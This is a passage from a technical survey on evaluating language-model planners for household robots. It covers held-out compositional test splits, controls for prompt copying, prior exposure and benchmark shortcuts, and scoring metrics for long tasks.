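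The last row describes the cleanest test of new combinations among these. In VirtualHome, Li, Puig and colleagues wrote each goal as a list of conditions with counts, so that "Inside(apple, fridge): 2" means two apples in the fridge. Of the 59 types of condition, the in-distribution tasks use 37, and the novel tasks use the other 22, which never occur in training. For example, training goals include plates and fridges, but only the test includes the goal of putting a plate in the fridge.

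Their agent is a fine-tuned GPT-2 that reads the goal, the actions so far and the objects in view, then picks the next action, such as grabbing the apple. It learned from 20,000 demonstrations generated by a symbolic planner with privileged information, so this was not a few-shot test. Episodes lasted at most 70 steps, and each test set had 100 tasks for each of five random seeds. To find out where the agent's ability came from, the researchers also trained three altered versions. The first started from random weights instead of GPT-2's pretrained weights, the second kept the pretrained weights frozen and trained only the parts around them, and the third averaged the words of the goal, the history and the observation into single vectors, which destroys their order.

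| Version | In-distribution | Novel tasks | Generalisation gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained and fine-tuned | 87.6% | 58.2% | 29.4 points |
| Random starting weights | 90.8% | 47.0% | 43.8 points |
| Pretrained weights frozen | 51.2% | 17.0% | 34.2 points |
| Word order removed | 74.0% | 2.0% | 72.0 points |

On in-distribution tasks, the version without pretraining scored 90.8% and the pretrained version scored 87.6%, but the error margins overlap, so it is fair to call this a tie. On novel tasks, the pretrained version scored 11.2 points higher. Someone who had only the in-distribution results would have concluded that pretraining was useless. Those results would have been even more misleading for the version without word order, which completed three-quarters of the familiar tasks and almost none of the new ones.

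The generalisation gap can mislead when reported alone, because an agent that fails every task has no gap. The frozen version has a smaller gap than the version with random starting weights (34.2 points against 43.8), but it completed 17.0% of the novel tasks against the other's 47.0%. Testers should report success rates on both seen and novel tasks.

The 43.6-point improvement that the paper's abstract credits to pretraining comes from comparing the full system with simpler networks that also differ from it in other ways. The fairer estimate for pretraining alone is 11.2 points.

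The novel tasks have 2 to 8 goal conditions and the in-distribution tasks 2 to 10, so the new tasks may have been slightly shorter. If so, the true drop in performance from new pairings is probably a little larger than the measured gap. The result also depends on plenty of data. The pretrained version completed 8.8% of the novel tasks with 100 demonstrations, 26.8% with 1,000 and 58.2% with 10,000. Doubling the data again brought no improvement.

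The same paper allows a rough comparison between odd placement and new pairings. For an agent that gathered its own training data, Li, Puig and colleagues used simpler tasks with a single goal condition. The agent completed 46.7% of the in-distribution tasks, 32.2% when objects started in random places, and 25.5% when the pairings were new. These three test sets have the same names as the earlier ones but different contents, and the researchers warn against comparing scores across the two experiments.

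### Changing one thing at a time

If a test changes the object, the position and the length of the task together, testers can't tell which change caused a low score. Macesanu and colleagues address this by building eight new tasks of three kinds: new objects in known tasks, combinations of known skills, and tasks similar to the training tasks but absent from them. They argue that without this control a tester can't tell generalisation from memorisation. Their main results pool the eight tasks, though, so readers can't tell which kind was hardest.

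A crossed design answers that question by testing every combination of familiar and new for two factors, such as the objects and their positions. *UMI-Bench 1.0* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) did this for motor policies on real robots, with ten tabletop tasks and 50 attempts per task for each policy. One factor was the objects, mostly their appearance, and the other was position, layout or, in one task, the speed of a turntable. Scores ranged from 0 to 100, with credit for partial completion.

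Averaged over the tasks and three policies, the score was 59.62 with nothing new, 53.45 with new objects, 45.33 with new positions and 40.19 with both. New objects lowered the score by about 6 points and new positions by about 14. Together they lowered it by 19, close to the sum, so the two effects seem to be mostly additive. A benchmark that reported only the combined condition would show a 19-point gap, but developers could not tell from it whether to collect demonstrations with more objects or with more positions.

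The ranking of policies can also depend on what is new in the test. In the task of packing objects into a basket and carrying it to a target, DreamZero led π0.5 by 97.78 to 88.89 when nothing was new. With new positions, π0.5 led by 71.56 to 66.88. With new objects in familiar positions, DreamZero led again, by 94.44 to 78.89. Each policy made only 9 or 16 attempts in each condition, so the reversal could be due to chance.

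*Compositional Visual Planning via Inference-Time Diffusion Scaling* (Zhang, Luo et al., 2026) describes a larger test, again with motor policies. Each of its four simulated scenes has N starting states and N goal states, giving N × N possible tasks. The training data covers N of these, and the other N × N − N are held out for testing. Across the four scenes, there are 18 in-distribution tasks and 82 out-of-distribution tasks, with 30 episodes for each. The training data contains all the pieces needed for the new tasks, so a policy that can recombine them should be able to do those tasks.

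In a scene with a cube, a standard policy that learns to reach a goal image completed 60% of the familiar pairs, and CompDiffuser, an earlier method that joins short motions into long ones, completed 32%. On new pairs, the standard policy fell to 24% and CompDiffuser scored 34%. Scores on new pairs vary a good deal between seeds, so CompDiffuser's lead there is uncertain, but the standard policy certainly lost its 28-point advantage. In another scene, Zhang and colleagues' method scored about the same as the standard policy on familiar pairs, 97% to 96%, and beat it on new ones, 96% to 42%.

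These policies choose movements rather than subgoals, so the numbers don't transfer to planners, but the design does. For long household tasks, the most useful factors to cross are probably length and combination, which gives four sets: short tasks with familiar pairings, short tasks with new pairings, and the same two for long tasks. The long set by Li, Cheng and colleagues corresponds only to long tasks with new pairings.

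### Holding out pairs in a small kitchen

The following procedure builds a test of new combinations for a planner. It uses an invented kitchen with five objects and four receptacles.

1. List the goals. Every object can go in or on every receptacle, which makes 20 pairs. In a real simulator, some pairs drop out at this point because the object doesn't fit or because the simulator can't check the result.

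2. Hold out some pairs. Here one pair per object is reserved for the test, and the other 15 are open to the example pool.

| | Fridge | Sink | Shelf | Table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | pool | pool | test | pool |
| Bread | pool | pool | pool | test |
| Mug | test | pool | pool | pool |
| Plate | pool | test | pool | pool |
| Spoon | pool | pool | test | pool |

It is best to draw the test pairs at random and redraw if the result breaks a rule. A tester who picks by hand tends to choose pairs that look novel, such as bread in the sink, but these are also strange, so the test would measure how well the planner handles strange requests.

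3. Check that every part occurs in the pool. Each row and column above has at least three open pairs, but a pool of 20 or 30 demonstrations may still happen to miss one of the objects or receptacles. If no demonstration opens the fridge, "put the mug in the fridge" tests a new action as well as a new pair. When the prompt holds only a few retrieved examples, the tester should look at the prompts too, because the relevant demonstration may be in the pool and never reach the model.

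The opposite mistake is to include a test pair in the pool. Suppose plate-in-sink is a test pair and the pool has a demonstration of "put a clean plate on the shelf". In the plan, the robot puts the plate in the sink to wash it, but the instruction doesn't mention the sink. The tester has to search the plans, because a search through the instructions would miss the pair.

4. Build long tasks from the pairs. Take three different objects and give each a destination. The kitchen allows 640 such tasks. In 270 of them, all three pairs are open to the pool. In 270, exactly one pair is a test pair, in 90 there are two, and in 10 all three are. With a pool of 30 demonstrations, at least 240 of the first 270 are new as whole tasks, although each of their pairs is allowed in the pool. They make a good control group, since they differ from the other tasks only in whether the pairs are new. Success that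 falls steadily from no test pairs to three would be strong evidence that new pairs are what hurts the planner.

Ten tasks with three new pairs are very few. Ten objects, again with one test pair each, would give 120. (How many a test needs depends on how small a difference it has to detect.)

5. Match length and difficulty. Putting something on the shelf takes four subgoals: go to the object, pick it up, go to the shelf, put it down. The fridge takes six, because the robot has to open and close it. In the grid above, the open pairs average 4.5 subgoals and the test pairs 4.4, which is close enough. Had the draw put three test pairs in the fridge column, the test tasks would have been longer and a drop in success would have been hard to read. The same people or the same template should write the instructions for both groups, so that the wording doesn't differ between them.

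Tasks with equally long plans can still differ in difficulty. For instance, the spoon may be hard for the detector to find. A second version of the planner, whose pool includes demonstrations of all 20 pairs, can show whether the test tasks are harder than the control tasks. If it does equally well on both, they are about equally hard, and the first planner's gap comes from the missing demonstrations. If it also does worse on the test tasks, part of the gap comes from their difficulty.

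6. Set aside pairs for development. A tester who cares about new pairs can adapt leave-one-out validation: remove every demonstration that contains one of the 15 open pairs, test on that pair, and repeat for the others. This tunes the prompt for new combinations without touching the test pairs.

7. Freeze the set. Before the final agent runs, the tester fixes the list of tasks, with the instruction, starting state and goal test for each, plus the simulator version and the random seeds. If the developers look at failures on this set and then change the prompt, the set has become tuning data and they need a new one.

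Freezing the test set takes more work on a physical robot because someone has to put the objects back by hand. Wang and colleagues give every episode a reference photograph and a file recording each object's position on a board with 5-centimetre squares, and they run all policies on the same list of episodes.

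## Ruling out copying, prior exposure and shortcuts

A planner can do well on a frozen test set without being able to plan. It may copy an example from its prompt and change the names, recall a solution from its training data, or follow a routine that happens to work on that benchmark. Any of these can produce the same success rate as planning, so a tester needs controls to tell them apart.

### Examples of the same type as the test

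ReAct, a widely used way of prompting agents, has the model write short lines of reasoning between its actions, such as "Now I find a spraybottle (2). Next, I need to take it." On ALFWorld, its prompt contains two worked examples of the same type as the test task, so an agent that has to heat an egg first sees two heating tasks. ReAct reports 71% success with PaLM, a Google model, against 45% when the examples had no reasoning lines, and attributes the difference to the reasoning.

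Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, tested another explanation, that the agent succeeds because the examples are so close to the task. They left the test tasks and the simulator alone and changed only the examples, in six ways:

- Synonyms: they replaced 36 names of objects and places, so that a fridge became a refrigerator. The test task kept the original names.
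- Another goal: the example's object goes to a different place from the test task's, and the agent in the example repeats some pointless steps.
- Shortest plans: the agent in the example goes straight to the object without searching.
- All types: the prompt has six examples, one of each ALFWorld type.
- One swapped: one of the two examples is of another type.
- Both swapped: both examples are of another type.

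The table gives the success rates from the revised study, *Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?* (Bhambri, Verma and Kambhampati, 2025). The revision adds a second version of GPT-4 and reports a baseline of 50.7% for GPT-3.5-Instruct, up from 44.7%. The GPT-3.5 models ran on 134 tasks and the others on 60.

| Examples in the prompt | GPT-3.5-Turbo | GPT-3.5-Instruct | GPT-4 (0314) | GPT-4 (0613) | Claude Opus |
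|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual prompt | 27.6% | 50.7% | 23.3% | 26.7% | 56.6% |
| Synonyms | 1.6% | 47.6% | 13.3% | 10% | 50% |
| Another goal | 30% | 42.5% | 23.3% | 20% | 46.6% |
| Shortest plans | 20.1% | 39.5% | 50% | 53.3% | 43.3% |
| All types | 32% | prompt too long | 23.3% | 23.3% | 50% |
| One swapped | 28.3% | 17.9% | 16.6% | 20% | 60% |
| Both swapped | 1.6% | 5.2% | 0% | 3.3% | 6.6% |

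With both examples swapped, the best result was 4 of 60 tasks, by Claude Opus. Verma and colleagues conclude that the models were retrieving from the prompt, not reasoning. One example of the right type was usually enough to prevent the collapse. When only one example was swapped, GPT-3.5-Instruct lost 33 points, but no other model lost more than 7.

The double swap also removed examples of commands that the agents needed. ALFWorld accepts commands only in a set form, such as "put apple 3 in/on sidetable 1", and the ReAct prompt doesn't list these forms, so the agent has to pick them up from the examples. Verma and colleagues paired the task types arbitrarily. For instance, tasks of putting an object somewhere came with examples of looking at an object under a lamp, cleaning tasks with cooling examples, and heating tasks with putting examples. For five of the six types, the examples therefore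 lacked a command that the task requires. A person who had never seen the "put" command probably wouldn't guess the "in/on" either. So part of the collapse may have happened only because the agents couldn't guess the simulator's wording.

The synonym test is also flawed. A find-and-replace apparently changed "pen" to "ballpointpen" and "pot" to "saucepan" inside other words, so the agent in the example types "oballpointpen refrigerator 1" to open the fridge and finds a "saucepanato" inside. If GPT-3.5-Turbo fell to 1.6% because it typed the garbled command, it was copying, but the result doesn't show how well it handles synonyms.

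Two smaller tests avoid these problems because their examples contain every command the task needs. When the task was to put two objects somewhere, GPT-3.5-Instruct completed 52% of tasks with two-object examples and 9% with one-object examples. It completed 18% of the one-object tasks with its usual examples and none with heating examples, although the heating examples include every step of putting an object away. These results are the study's best evidence of copying, and the two-object result is directly relevant to long tasks because the agent only had to do the same thing twice. But both tests used a single model from 2023, and ALFWorld's 134 test tasks include only 17 of the two-object type.

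The prompt's format mattered as much as some of the examples. With the same two examples, the newer GPT-4 completed 70.0% of the tasks when the reasoning lines were left out and 26.7% when they were included. Claude models scored zero until Verma and colleagues added a sentence telling them to give one action at a time, but the same sentence cut GPT-3.5-Turbo's success to about 1%. Bhambri and colleagues left GPT-4o out of their ALFWorld results because it scored zero with every prompt, yet *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents* (2026) reports 48.0% for it. A score near zero is a reason to read the transcripts before drawing conclusions about planning.

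### What newer agents do

ALFWorld scores have since risen to about 90%, mostly through training on the benchmark. *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025) reports 88.1% for a trained agent and 91.0% when that agent chose the best of several candidates, compared with 76.1% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning*, a trained model with 1.5 billion parameters reached 91.4%, 31 points more than Gemini 2.5 Pro. The trained agents practised ALFWorld's six task types at length, so their scores don't show whether an agent can generalise from two examples.

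General models without that training still perform unevenly across task types. *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (2026) reports that six models completed between 38.8% and 64.2% of ALFWorld tasks, with lower scores on the types that need an extra operation between picking up an object and putting it down. GPT Luna, for instance, completed 87.5% of the tasks that involve putting one object somewhere but 19.0% of the cooling tasks. In *Self-Improving Agents with World Model Predictive Paths* (2026), the open model Gemma-4-26B with ReAct completed 95.8% of the one-object tasks and none of the cleaning, heating, cooling or lamp tasks.

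The same paper's own method, running on the same model, completed 74.2% of the cleaning tasks and 95.2% of the cooling tasks at the first attempt, so those zeros came from something missing in the ReAct set-up, not from a limit on the model's planning. The overall rate of 20.1% hides this, so testers should always break success down by task type.

The best evidence that recent models can plan without similar examples comes from non-household tasks. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested language models on 360 formal planning tasks from eight domains, such as stacking blocks and delivering packages. Each prompt stated the domain's rules and included two worked examples from other domains, which is close to the "both swapped" condition. GPT-3.5 solved none of the tasks, GPT-5 solved 205, and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, compared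 with 234 for the best conventional planning program. Some of the correct plans were over 200 steps long.

The 2024 results therefore can't represent current models. But Corrêa and colleagues included the full rules and the complete starting state in their prompts, whereas a household agent has to search for objects and may have to work out which commands exist. Their result suggests that a fair swap test should tell the agent the rules.

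### A protocol for swapping examples

With a few fixes, Verma and colleagues' variations can serve as a control for any few-shot planner. Every prompt includes the same list of commands and description of the answer format, so that changing the examples doesn't also change what the agent knows about the simulator. The tester then runs the same test tasks under several conditions.

| Examples in the prompt | What a large drop from the usual prompt suggests |
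|---|---|
| None | The examples supply more than the format |
| Same type, other objects and destinations | The planner copies names or places |
| Every type except the test task's | The planner needs a plan of the same type to follow |
| Same operations, shorter task (one object where the test has two) | The planner can't extend a plan |
| Synonyms for objects and places | The planner matches words |
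| Plans attached to the wrong instructions | The planner uses the plans' content |

The test in the last row is also informative if success doesn't fall when the plans and instructions no longer match. In that case, the examples were probably only showing the planner what an answer looks like, and the method is close to zero-shot, whatever its label.

All conditions should use the same number of examples where possible. The tester should also read a sample of the finished prompts, which would have caught the "oballpointpen". In the third condition, the tester should check that the remaining examples and the command list together contain every command the test task needs. The tester has to run the whole set on each language model, because the variations affected the models in the 2024 study so differently.

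Another baseline is a copying script, which finds the most similar demonstration in the pool for each test task, replaces the object and destination, and runs the plan. If the pool contains "put a clean mug on the shelf", the script can do "put a clean plate on the table" without any planning. It fails on "put a clean plate and a heated apple on the table", because no single demonstration has that structure. If the script does nearly as well as the planner, the test tasks are too similar to the demonstrations to show that the planner does more than copy.

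### What the model may have seen before

Swapping the examples controls only for what is in the prompt. The language model may also have seen the benchmark in its training text, whose contents developers rarely publish. An article in Communications of the ACM compares this to the interview question "why are manhole covers round?", which may have revealed something about the first candidates who heard it but now mostly identifies those who have studied common interview questions.

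ALFWorld's games and the code containing ReAct's prompts are public. Research papers, including Verma and colleagues' paper, print whole solved episodes in their appendices. *Illusion or Algorithm?* (2025) cites one audit that found contamination levels between 1% and 45% across widely used language benchmarks, and another that found models did surprisingly well on tasks released before their training data was compiled.

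Little direct evidence exists on prior exposure in household planning. There seems to be no published estimate of how much of ALFRED, ALFWorld or VirtualHome is in any model's training data. Exposure is plausible, but nobody has measured its effect on planners' scores.

*Illusion or Algorithm?* counts both recalling an exact answer and drawing on similar text as memorisation. For a household planner, only recall of the benchmark's tasks is a clear problem. General household knowledge also comes from training text, but supplying it is part of the reason for using a language model. A good test would remove memory of the benchmark while keeping this general knowledge, but no available test does this perfectly.

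Renaming the parts of a task can show whether a model relies on familiar names. PlanBench, a benchmark of formal planning tasks, replaces the names of actions, properties and objects with misleading ones, according to a survey by Li and colleagues. This does not affect a conventional planning program, which uses only the structure of the task. Corrêa and colleagues used random strings instead, and the number of tasks solved fell from 245 to 231 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, from 205 to 152 for GPT-5, and from 157 to 93 for DeepSeek-R1.

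A model can still recognise a task after its names are replaced. Gemini 3.1 Pro's written reasoning shows that it often identified four of the eight domains from their structure alone, including the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, but never the other four. If recognition had been raising its score, renaming should have hurt it less in the domains it recognised. Instead, it solved 7 fewer renamed tasks in each group, falling from 104 to 97 in the recognised domains and from 141 to 134 in the others. Recall of known domains therefore doesn't explain most of its success.

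Replacing object names with invented words is a poor control for household tasks. If the fridge becomes "xqv", the planner can no longer apply its knowledge that fridges cool things and often contain food, which a household planner should use. A fall in success could then mean either that the planner had memorised the benchmark or that it had been using common sense. A tester can reduce the problem by defining the invented word ("a dorl is a cupboard that keeps food cold"), so that the text keeps its meaning but no longer matches anything the planner may have memorised.

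The tester can change a rule that every memorised solution relies on. For example, the instructions might tell the agent that the microwave is broken and that it must heat food on the stove. A planner that repeats a memorised plan will still go to the microwave. Success under the new rule is good evidence that the planner uses what it has just learned. Failure is harder to interpret, because a strong general habit of heating food in the microwave would produce the same mistake as memorising the benchmark. The simulator also has to support the new rule.

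Corrêa and colleagues generated 45 new tasks per domain, which rules out memorised solutions to those tasks. The tasks were also much larger than familiar ones, with up to 477 blocks, compared with at most 5 in PlanBench. The planner may still have practised on similar tasks, and if the new tasks are harder or easier than the old ones, the tester can't tell whether a difference in scores comes from prior exposure or difficulty. It is best to generate the new tasks with the same procedure as the public ones, match their types and lengths, and run both sets. If the planner does much better on the public set, prior exposure or tuning to that set is the likely reason.

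Keeping the test tasks private stops later models from training on them, but other researchers can't inspect them. Sending the tasks to a commercial model also reveals them to the company that runs it, so a private set works best if its owner replaces it from time to time.

An agent can also gain exposure to the test environments during the test. *Fact-Augmented Lookahead Planning for LLM Agents* (Holt, Pouplin and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that writes down facts after each episode, such as which container holds an object, and uses them in later ones. Over 300 steps in each of three sampled ALFWorld environments, it collected a total reward of between 19.5 and 22.9, against 12.5 to 12.8 for ReAct. This is a fair measure of learning from experience, but in a few-shot test of unseen tasks, the notes would amount to extra demonstrations from the test set. The tester should therefore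 clear the agent's memory between episodes or report how many attempts it had in each room.

### A script that solves ALFWorld

Even a planner that has never seen the benchmark can score well if the tasks allow a shortcut. In *Rethinking Task Success for Embodied LLM Agents*, Chen and Chen (2026) wrote Patrol, a script with no language model, to find out how little an agent needs to know to complete ALFWorld. Patrol visits cupboards, tables and other receptacles in a fixed order, based on how often each kind held the target object in the training games. At each stop it checks only whether the target is there. Once it finds the object, it runs a fixed sequence for the task type, such as take, clean, put.

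Patrol completed all 134 of ALFWorld's unseen games, taking 9.7 steps on average. The benchmark's own expert program completed 90.3%, even though it has access to hidden information about the room. So these "unseen" games are neither very new nor very long, and a high score on them is weak evidence about long tasks.

The script doesn't prove that language agents solve the games in the same way. A capable agent would also look for bowls in cupboards first. To see what agents actually use, Chen and Chen disrupted the games. Many trained agents receive two inputs at every step: a description of what is visible and a list of the commands currently allowed. The list gives away the answer, because "take bowl 1 from cabinet 4" appears on it only if the bowl is there. (This is why the fixed command list in the swap protocol must stay the same throughout the episode.)

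They tested an agent called GiGPO-7B, trained on ALFWorld, and the untrained model it started from, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on the 134 unseen games.

| Condition | GiGPO-7B | Untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Normal game | 91.8% | 18.7% |
| All descriptions blank | 74.6% | 9.7% |
| False "take" commands added to the list | 83.6% | 19.4% |
| Both | 23.9% | 8.2% |
| 30% of handling actions fail silently | 87.3% | 10.4% |
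| Task includes a correct hint about the object's location | 99.3% | 36.6% |
| Task includes a false hint | 64.9% | 3.0% |

When Chen and Chen blanked the trained agent's descriptions, it still completed three-quarters of the games. Success collapsed when they disrupted both inputs, so the agent needed at least one of them. It also responded little to whether its actions had worked. After an action failed silently, the agent retried it in only 13 of 403 cases, and it usually recovered later, when the next command was impossible. When given a false hint, it went to the named place first in every game.

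Some of these drops may have occurred because, as Chen and Chen point out, the agents had never encountered silent failures or false commands in training. The agents might cope better after some practice. Chen and Chen also ran each game only once per agent. The blank-description result most undermines the usual interpretation of the score, however, and it doesn't depend on the agent handling a new kind of event.

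These controls also work for prompted planners with little change. A tester can blank the observations, state a false location, or make an action fail without reporting it, then measure how much success changes. The tester should also run a fixed script for comparison. This is practical on ALFRED because it has only seven task types, and Zhai and colleagues note that several methods for it already use hand-designed action sequences for each type. If a program that recognises the type and fills in the object names succeeds nearly as often as the planner, the benchmark is mainly testing whether a planner can recognise the task.

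The effect of a disruption is easier to interpret when each disrupted run is paired with an undisturbed one. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) did this for motor policies in *LIBERO-MAX*, running each of 8,000 cases twice with identical actions up to a certain moment. In only one of the two runs, something then changed, such as the position of the target or the camera. All fourteen policies did worse after the change, by 11.0 to 25.7 points. SmolVLA lost the fewest points, but it had completed only 26.1% of the undisturbed cases and failed 56.1% of those after the change. A planner test can use the same design by replaying the first few subgoals in both runs and then moving the mug in one.

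### High scores from very small models

*What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?* (Jiang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) audits five motor-policy benchmarks for similar weaknesses. Most of its tests have a counterpart for planners.

LIBERO is a set of simulated table-top tasks with written instructions, and researchers often take a high score as a sign that a policy understands language and generalises broadly. Jiang and colleagues built a deliberately limited probe, a model with 90 million parameters that can't process text. LIBERO's instructions come from a fixed public set, so they could replace each instruction with a task number and train the probe on what to do for each number. It scored 99.0%, 100.0%, 98.8% and 92.4% on the four suites. OpenVLA, which has 7 billion parameters, scores between 53.7% and 88.4%, and the best published results are between 98.8% and 100%.

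Those probe scores are somewhat inflated, because Jiang and colleagues chose the saved version of each probe that did best on the test itself. The final versions still scored between 88.0% and 99.4%. The same kind of probe scored only 18.8% on another benchmark, RoboCasa, where the best result is 79.2%, so the diagnostic does separate benchmarks with this shortcut from those without it. Jiang and colleagues note that policies with high LIBERO scores may still be capable, since the probes show only that a high score is possible without that capability.

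For planners, the equivalent is to replace the instruction with a code for its task type plus the names of the objects. If the score barely changes, the test didn't require the planner to understand the instruction.

Models can also overfit to the particular set-ups in a benchmark. CALVIN scores a policy on how many of five table-top tasks it completes in a row. In training, the blocks can start anywhere within a range, but the official test always puts them in the same positions. When Jiang and colleagues varied the test positions within the training range, X-VLA's average fell from 4.17 tasks to 3.14, GR-1's from 3.24 to 2.50 and RoboFlamingo's from 2.37 to 1.87. Since the new positions were no more unusual than those in training, the policies had probably adapted to the fixed positions in the official test.

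Jiang and colleagues add that later policies show larger drops, which might suggest that the field is increasingly overfitting. But the three policies lost 25%, 23% and 21% of their starting scores, so the trend is slight.

They also checked whether policies had adapted to the exact test cases by drawing new ones with the benchmark's own generator. The new cases changed LIBERO scores by less than a percentage point and CALVIN scores by at most 0.11 tasks. A score can therefore hold steady on new cases from the same generator but fall by a quarter when the range of starting positions is slightly wider. Anyone testing a planner should generate new games of the usual kind and also put objects in places that the training data allows but the test set never uses. Planners could also be fitted to their test cases, because developers have spent years adjusting prompts, action names and rules on the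 same few ALFRED and ALFWorld task sets. Nobody seems to have run both checks on planners.

The audit's last diagnostic concerns the source of the training data. SimplerEnv tests policies in a simulated copy of a real robot's workspace. The standard training data is recordings of the real robot, so a high score looks like successful transfer from reality to simulation. X-VLA, with 900 million parameters, completed 92 of 96 test episodes. Jiang and colleagues then trained four policies of 22 million parameters, one per task, on 120 demonstrations each. They recorded the demonstrations in the simulator, with the objects within a few millimetres of their official test positions. Together the four policies completed 91 of 96 episodes. A small model trained on the standard real-robot recordings completed none.

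SimplerEnv's rules allow this, because they don't restrict the training data. Few-shot planning has the same gap if a paper fixes the number of demonstrations but not their source. A hundred demonstrations written with the test set in mind could easily help a planner more than thousands of unrelated ones. The simplest remedy is to give every planner in a comparison the same pool of demonstrations. Where that isn't possible, the tester can measure how similar each test task is to its nearest demonstration and report success separately for close and distant tasks. Bhambri and colleagues tried a preliminary version of this on ALFWorld and found that success fell considerably when the examples and the task didn't match. If a planner's success drops steeply with distance, its overall success rate depends mainly on how many test tasks closely resemble a demonstration in the pool.

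## Scoring long tasks and locating the failure

Once a tester has fixed the examples and the test tasks, the next job is to score each episode. All-or-nothing success rates fall quickly as tasks get longer. Suppose a task needs ten steps and the agent gets each one right 95% of the time, whatever happened at the others. It will complete the task 0.95¹⁰ of the time, or about 60%. For a seventeen-subgoal plan like the one for the hot potato slice, the figure is 42%. With N steps and a chance p of getting each one right,

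P(all steps right) = pᴺ.

Even if an agent completes each step independently with probability 0.99, its chance of completing the whole task drops below one half at 69 steps, according to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026). An agent can therefore do far worse on long tasks than on short ones even if it is just as reliable at each step.

### Mistakes that the agent repairs and mistakes that persist

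The formula is only a baseline, because it treats every mistake as final and every step as independent. A robot that opens the wrong cupboard can use a few more steps to try the next one, but it can't undo slicing an apple.

*APIFlow-Bench* (2026) measured how far off the formula can be, though it tested agents that make long chains of requests to software services, not robots. GPT-5.5 completed 94.9% of single segments, so the formula predicts that it would complete about 35% of 20-segment chains, but it completed 72.7%. Part of the gap comes from the grader, which checks mainly the final answer and state, so an agent can make some errors along the way and still pass. Household benchmarks also grade the final state, so multiplying step accuracies may underestimate success there too.

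Mistakes also cluster. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) reports that software-engineering agents got 40.4% of steps wrong right after a wrong step and 3.0% right after a correct one. Of the runs with a first mistake, 69.5% never recovered. If a ten-step task followed that pattern, about 72% of runs would contain no mistake at all, against 61% for independent steps with the same overall error rate. Persistent errors concentrate the damage in fewer runs. (Some of the clustering may only mean that hard tasks produce many errors, as *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cautions.)

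When tasks differ in difficulty, a plot of success against length can suggest that the agent becomes more reliable later in a task, even when the steps within each task are independent. Suppose half the tasks are so easy that the agent never errs, and on the other half it gets 90% of steps right. The average step accuracy is 95%, but success is 67% at ten steps and 56% at twenty, compared with 60% and 36% if every step in every task had a 95% chance of success. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) makes the general point that results from many different tasks can't separate how the risk of failure changes within a task from how the tasks differ. It helps to build long tasks out of short ones that the agent has also attempted separately, and to record every step.

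### Credit for part of the task

Goal-condition success gives credit for partial completion. If a task has K conditions and gₖ is 1 when condition k holds at the end and 0 otherwise, the score for the episode is

GC = (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_K) / K.

Efficiency measures multiply a score by the ratio of a reference length to the agent's own. For a score s, which can be either success or GC,

weighted score = s × L* / max(L*, L),

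where L* is the number of actions in a reference execution and L is the number the agent took. Researchers often call the version for success SPL, short for success weighted by path length.

The hot potato slice task has four conditions. Suppose the reference takes 60 actions. In one episode, the agent slices the potato, carries a cold slice to the counter and stops after 80 actions. In another, it makes the same mistake but notices, heats the slice, brings it back and stops after 120 actions.

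| Score | Stops with a cold slice | Goes back and heats it |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 0 | 1 |
| GC | 0.5 | 1 |
| Weighted success | 0 | 0.5 |
| Weighted GC | 0.375 | 0.5 |

Success gives the cold slice a zero, the same score as an episode in which the robot never moved. GC gives partial credit, but an average GC of 50% could come from an agent that finishes half its tasks or from one that half-finishes all of them, and only the first is much use in a kitchen. The conditions also don't represent equal amounts of work. In an ALFRED episode that Huang and colleagues describe, a DeepSeek model cleaned the soap and put it in the bathtub, but the correct destination was the bathtub's basin, which the simulator treats as a separate object. The agent met only one of three conditions. It probably missed the other two because of the same wrong destination, since ALFRED usually checks both that the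 object is in place and that the one in place is clean. Gemini 3.8 Flash made the same mistake but then moved the soap to the basin and met all three conditions.

A weighted success of 0.5 is ambiguous in a similar way. The agent may have failed half its tasks, or completed all of them with twice as many actions as the reference. ALFRED's reference comes from a planning program that knows where everything is, so an agent that has to search loses points for it. Even people, who completed 91% of a sample of ALFRED's tasks, scored 86% after weighting. An agent that gives up after three actions loses nothing for inefficiency, because of the max in the formula.

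Ye and colleagues add an optimality rate, the share of plans whose length exceeds the shortest possible by at most K. With K = 0, their planner had an optimality rate of 83% and a success rate of 85%, so nearly all the plans that worked were also the shortest possible. Reporting the two rates separately is clearer than multiplying them.

### Correct plans that end in failure

None of these scores shows whether the planner or the controller caused a failure. On validation tasks in unseen rooms, with step-by-step instructions, between 46.59% and 68.31% of LLM-Planner's plans were correct, yet the agent completed only 15.36% of the tasks. Song and colleagues give a range because the plan changes during the episode. The lower figure compares the whole plan with the reference plan, whether or not the controller could carry it out. The upper figure counts only the part the controller had carried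 out by the end.

Even if every completed task had a correct plan, at least 31% of all tasks had a correct plan and still failed (46.59% plan accuracy minus 15.36% task success). Those tasks make up 37% of the failures, or 63% if the upper plan-accuracy figure is more accurate, and a better planner would not have prevented them. The same table lists plan accuracy for HLSM's own planner, but the lower figure is identical to HLSM's goal-condition success on both validation sets (31.24% and 38.74%). This looks like a copying error, so the figure can't be used for comparison.

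Plan accuracy undercounts valid plans because it requires an exact match with the reference plan. Suppose the task is to put a mug on the shelf, a plate on the table and a spoon in the sink. The robot can do these in any of six orders, but the reference contains only one. A planner that always produced a valid plan but picked the order at random would score 17%. With four objects, it would score 4%. The undercount grows with task length, so it is worst on the long tasks the test is meant to measure. Running the plan and checking the final state avoids this problem.

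When a robot runs the plan, controller errors affect the score unless the controller is close to perfect. Ye and colleagues had people operate the robot by remote control, for their own planner and for the baselines, so that clumsy grasping wouldn't affect the scores. A language model first judged each plan, and human experts made the final judgement. This isolates the planner well, but nothing goes wrong during execution, so the test can't show whether the planner would notice a dropped cup and recover. A human operator may also resolve vague steps without thinking about it, since "pick up the cup" is easy for a person who can see which cup is meant. Ye and colleagues also assume that the planner can see everything relevant, which removes the searching that makes many household tasks long.

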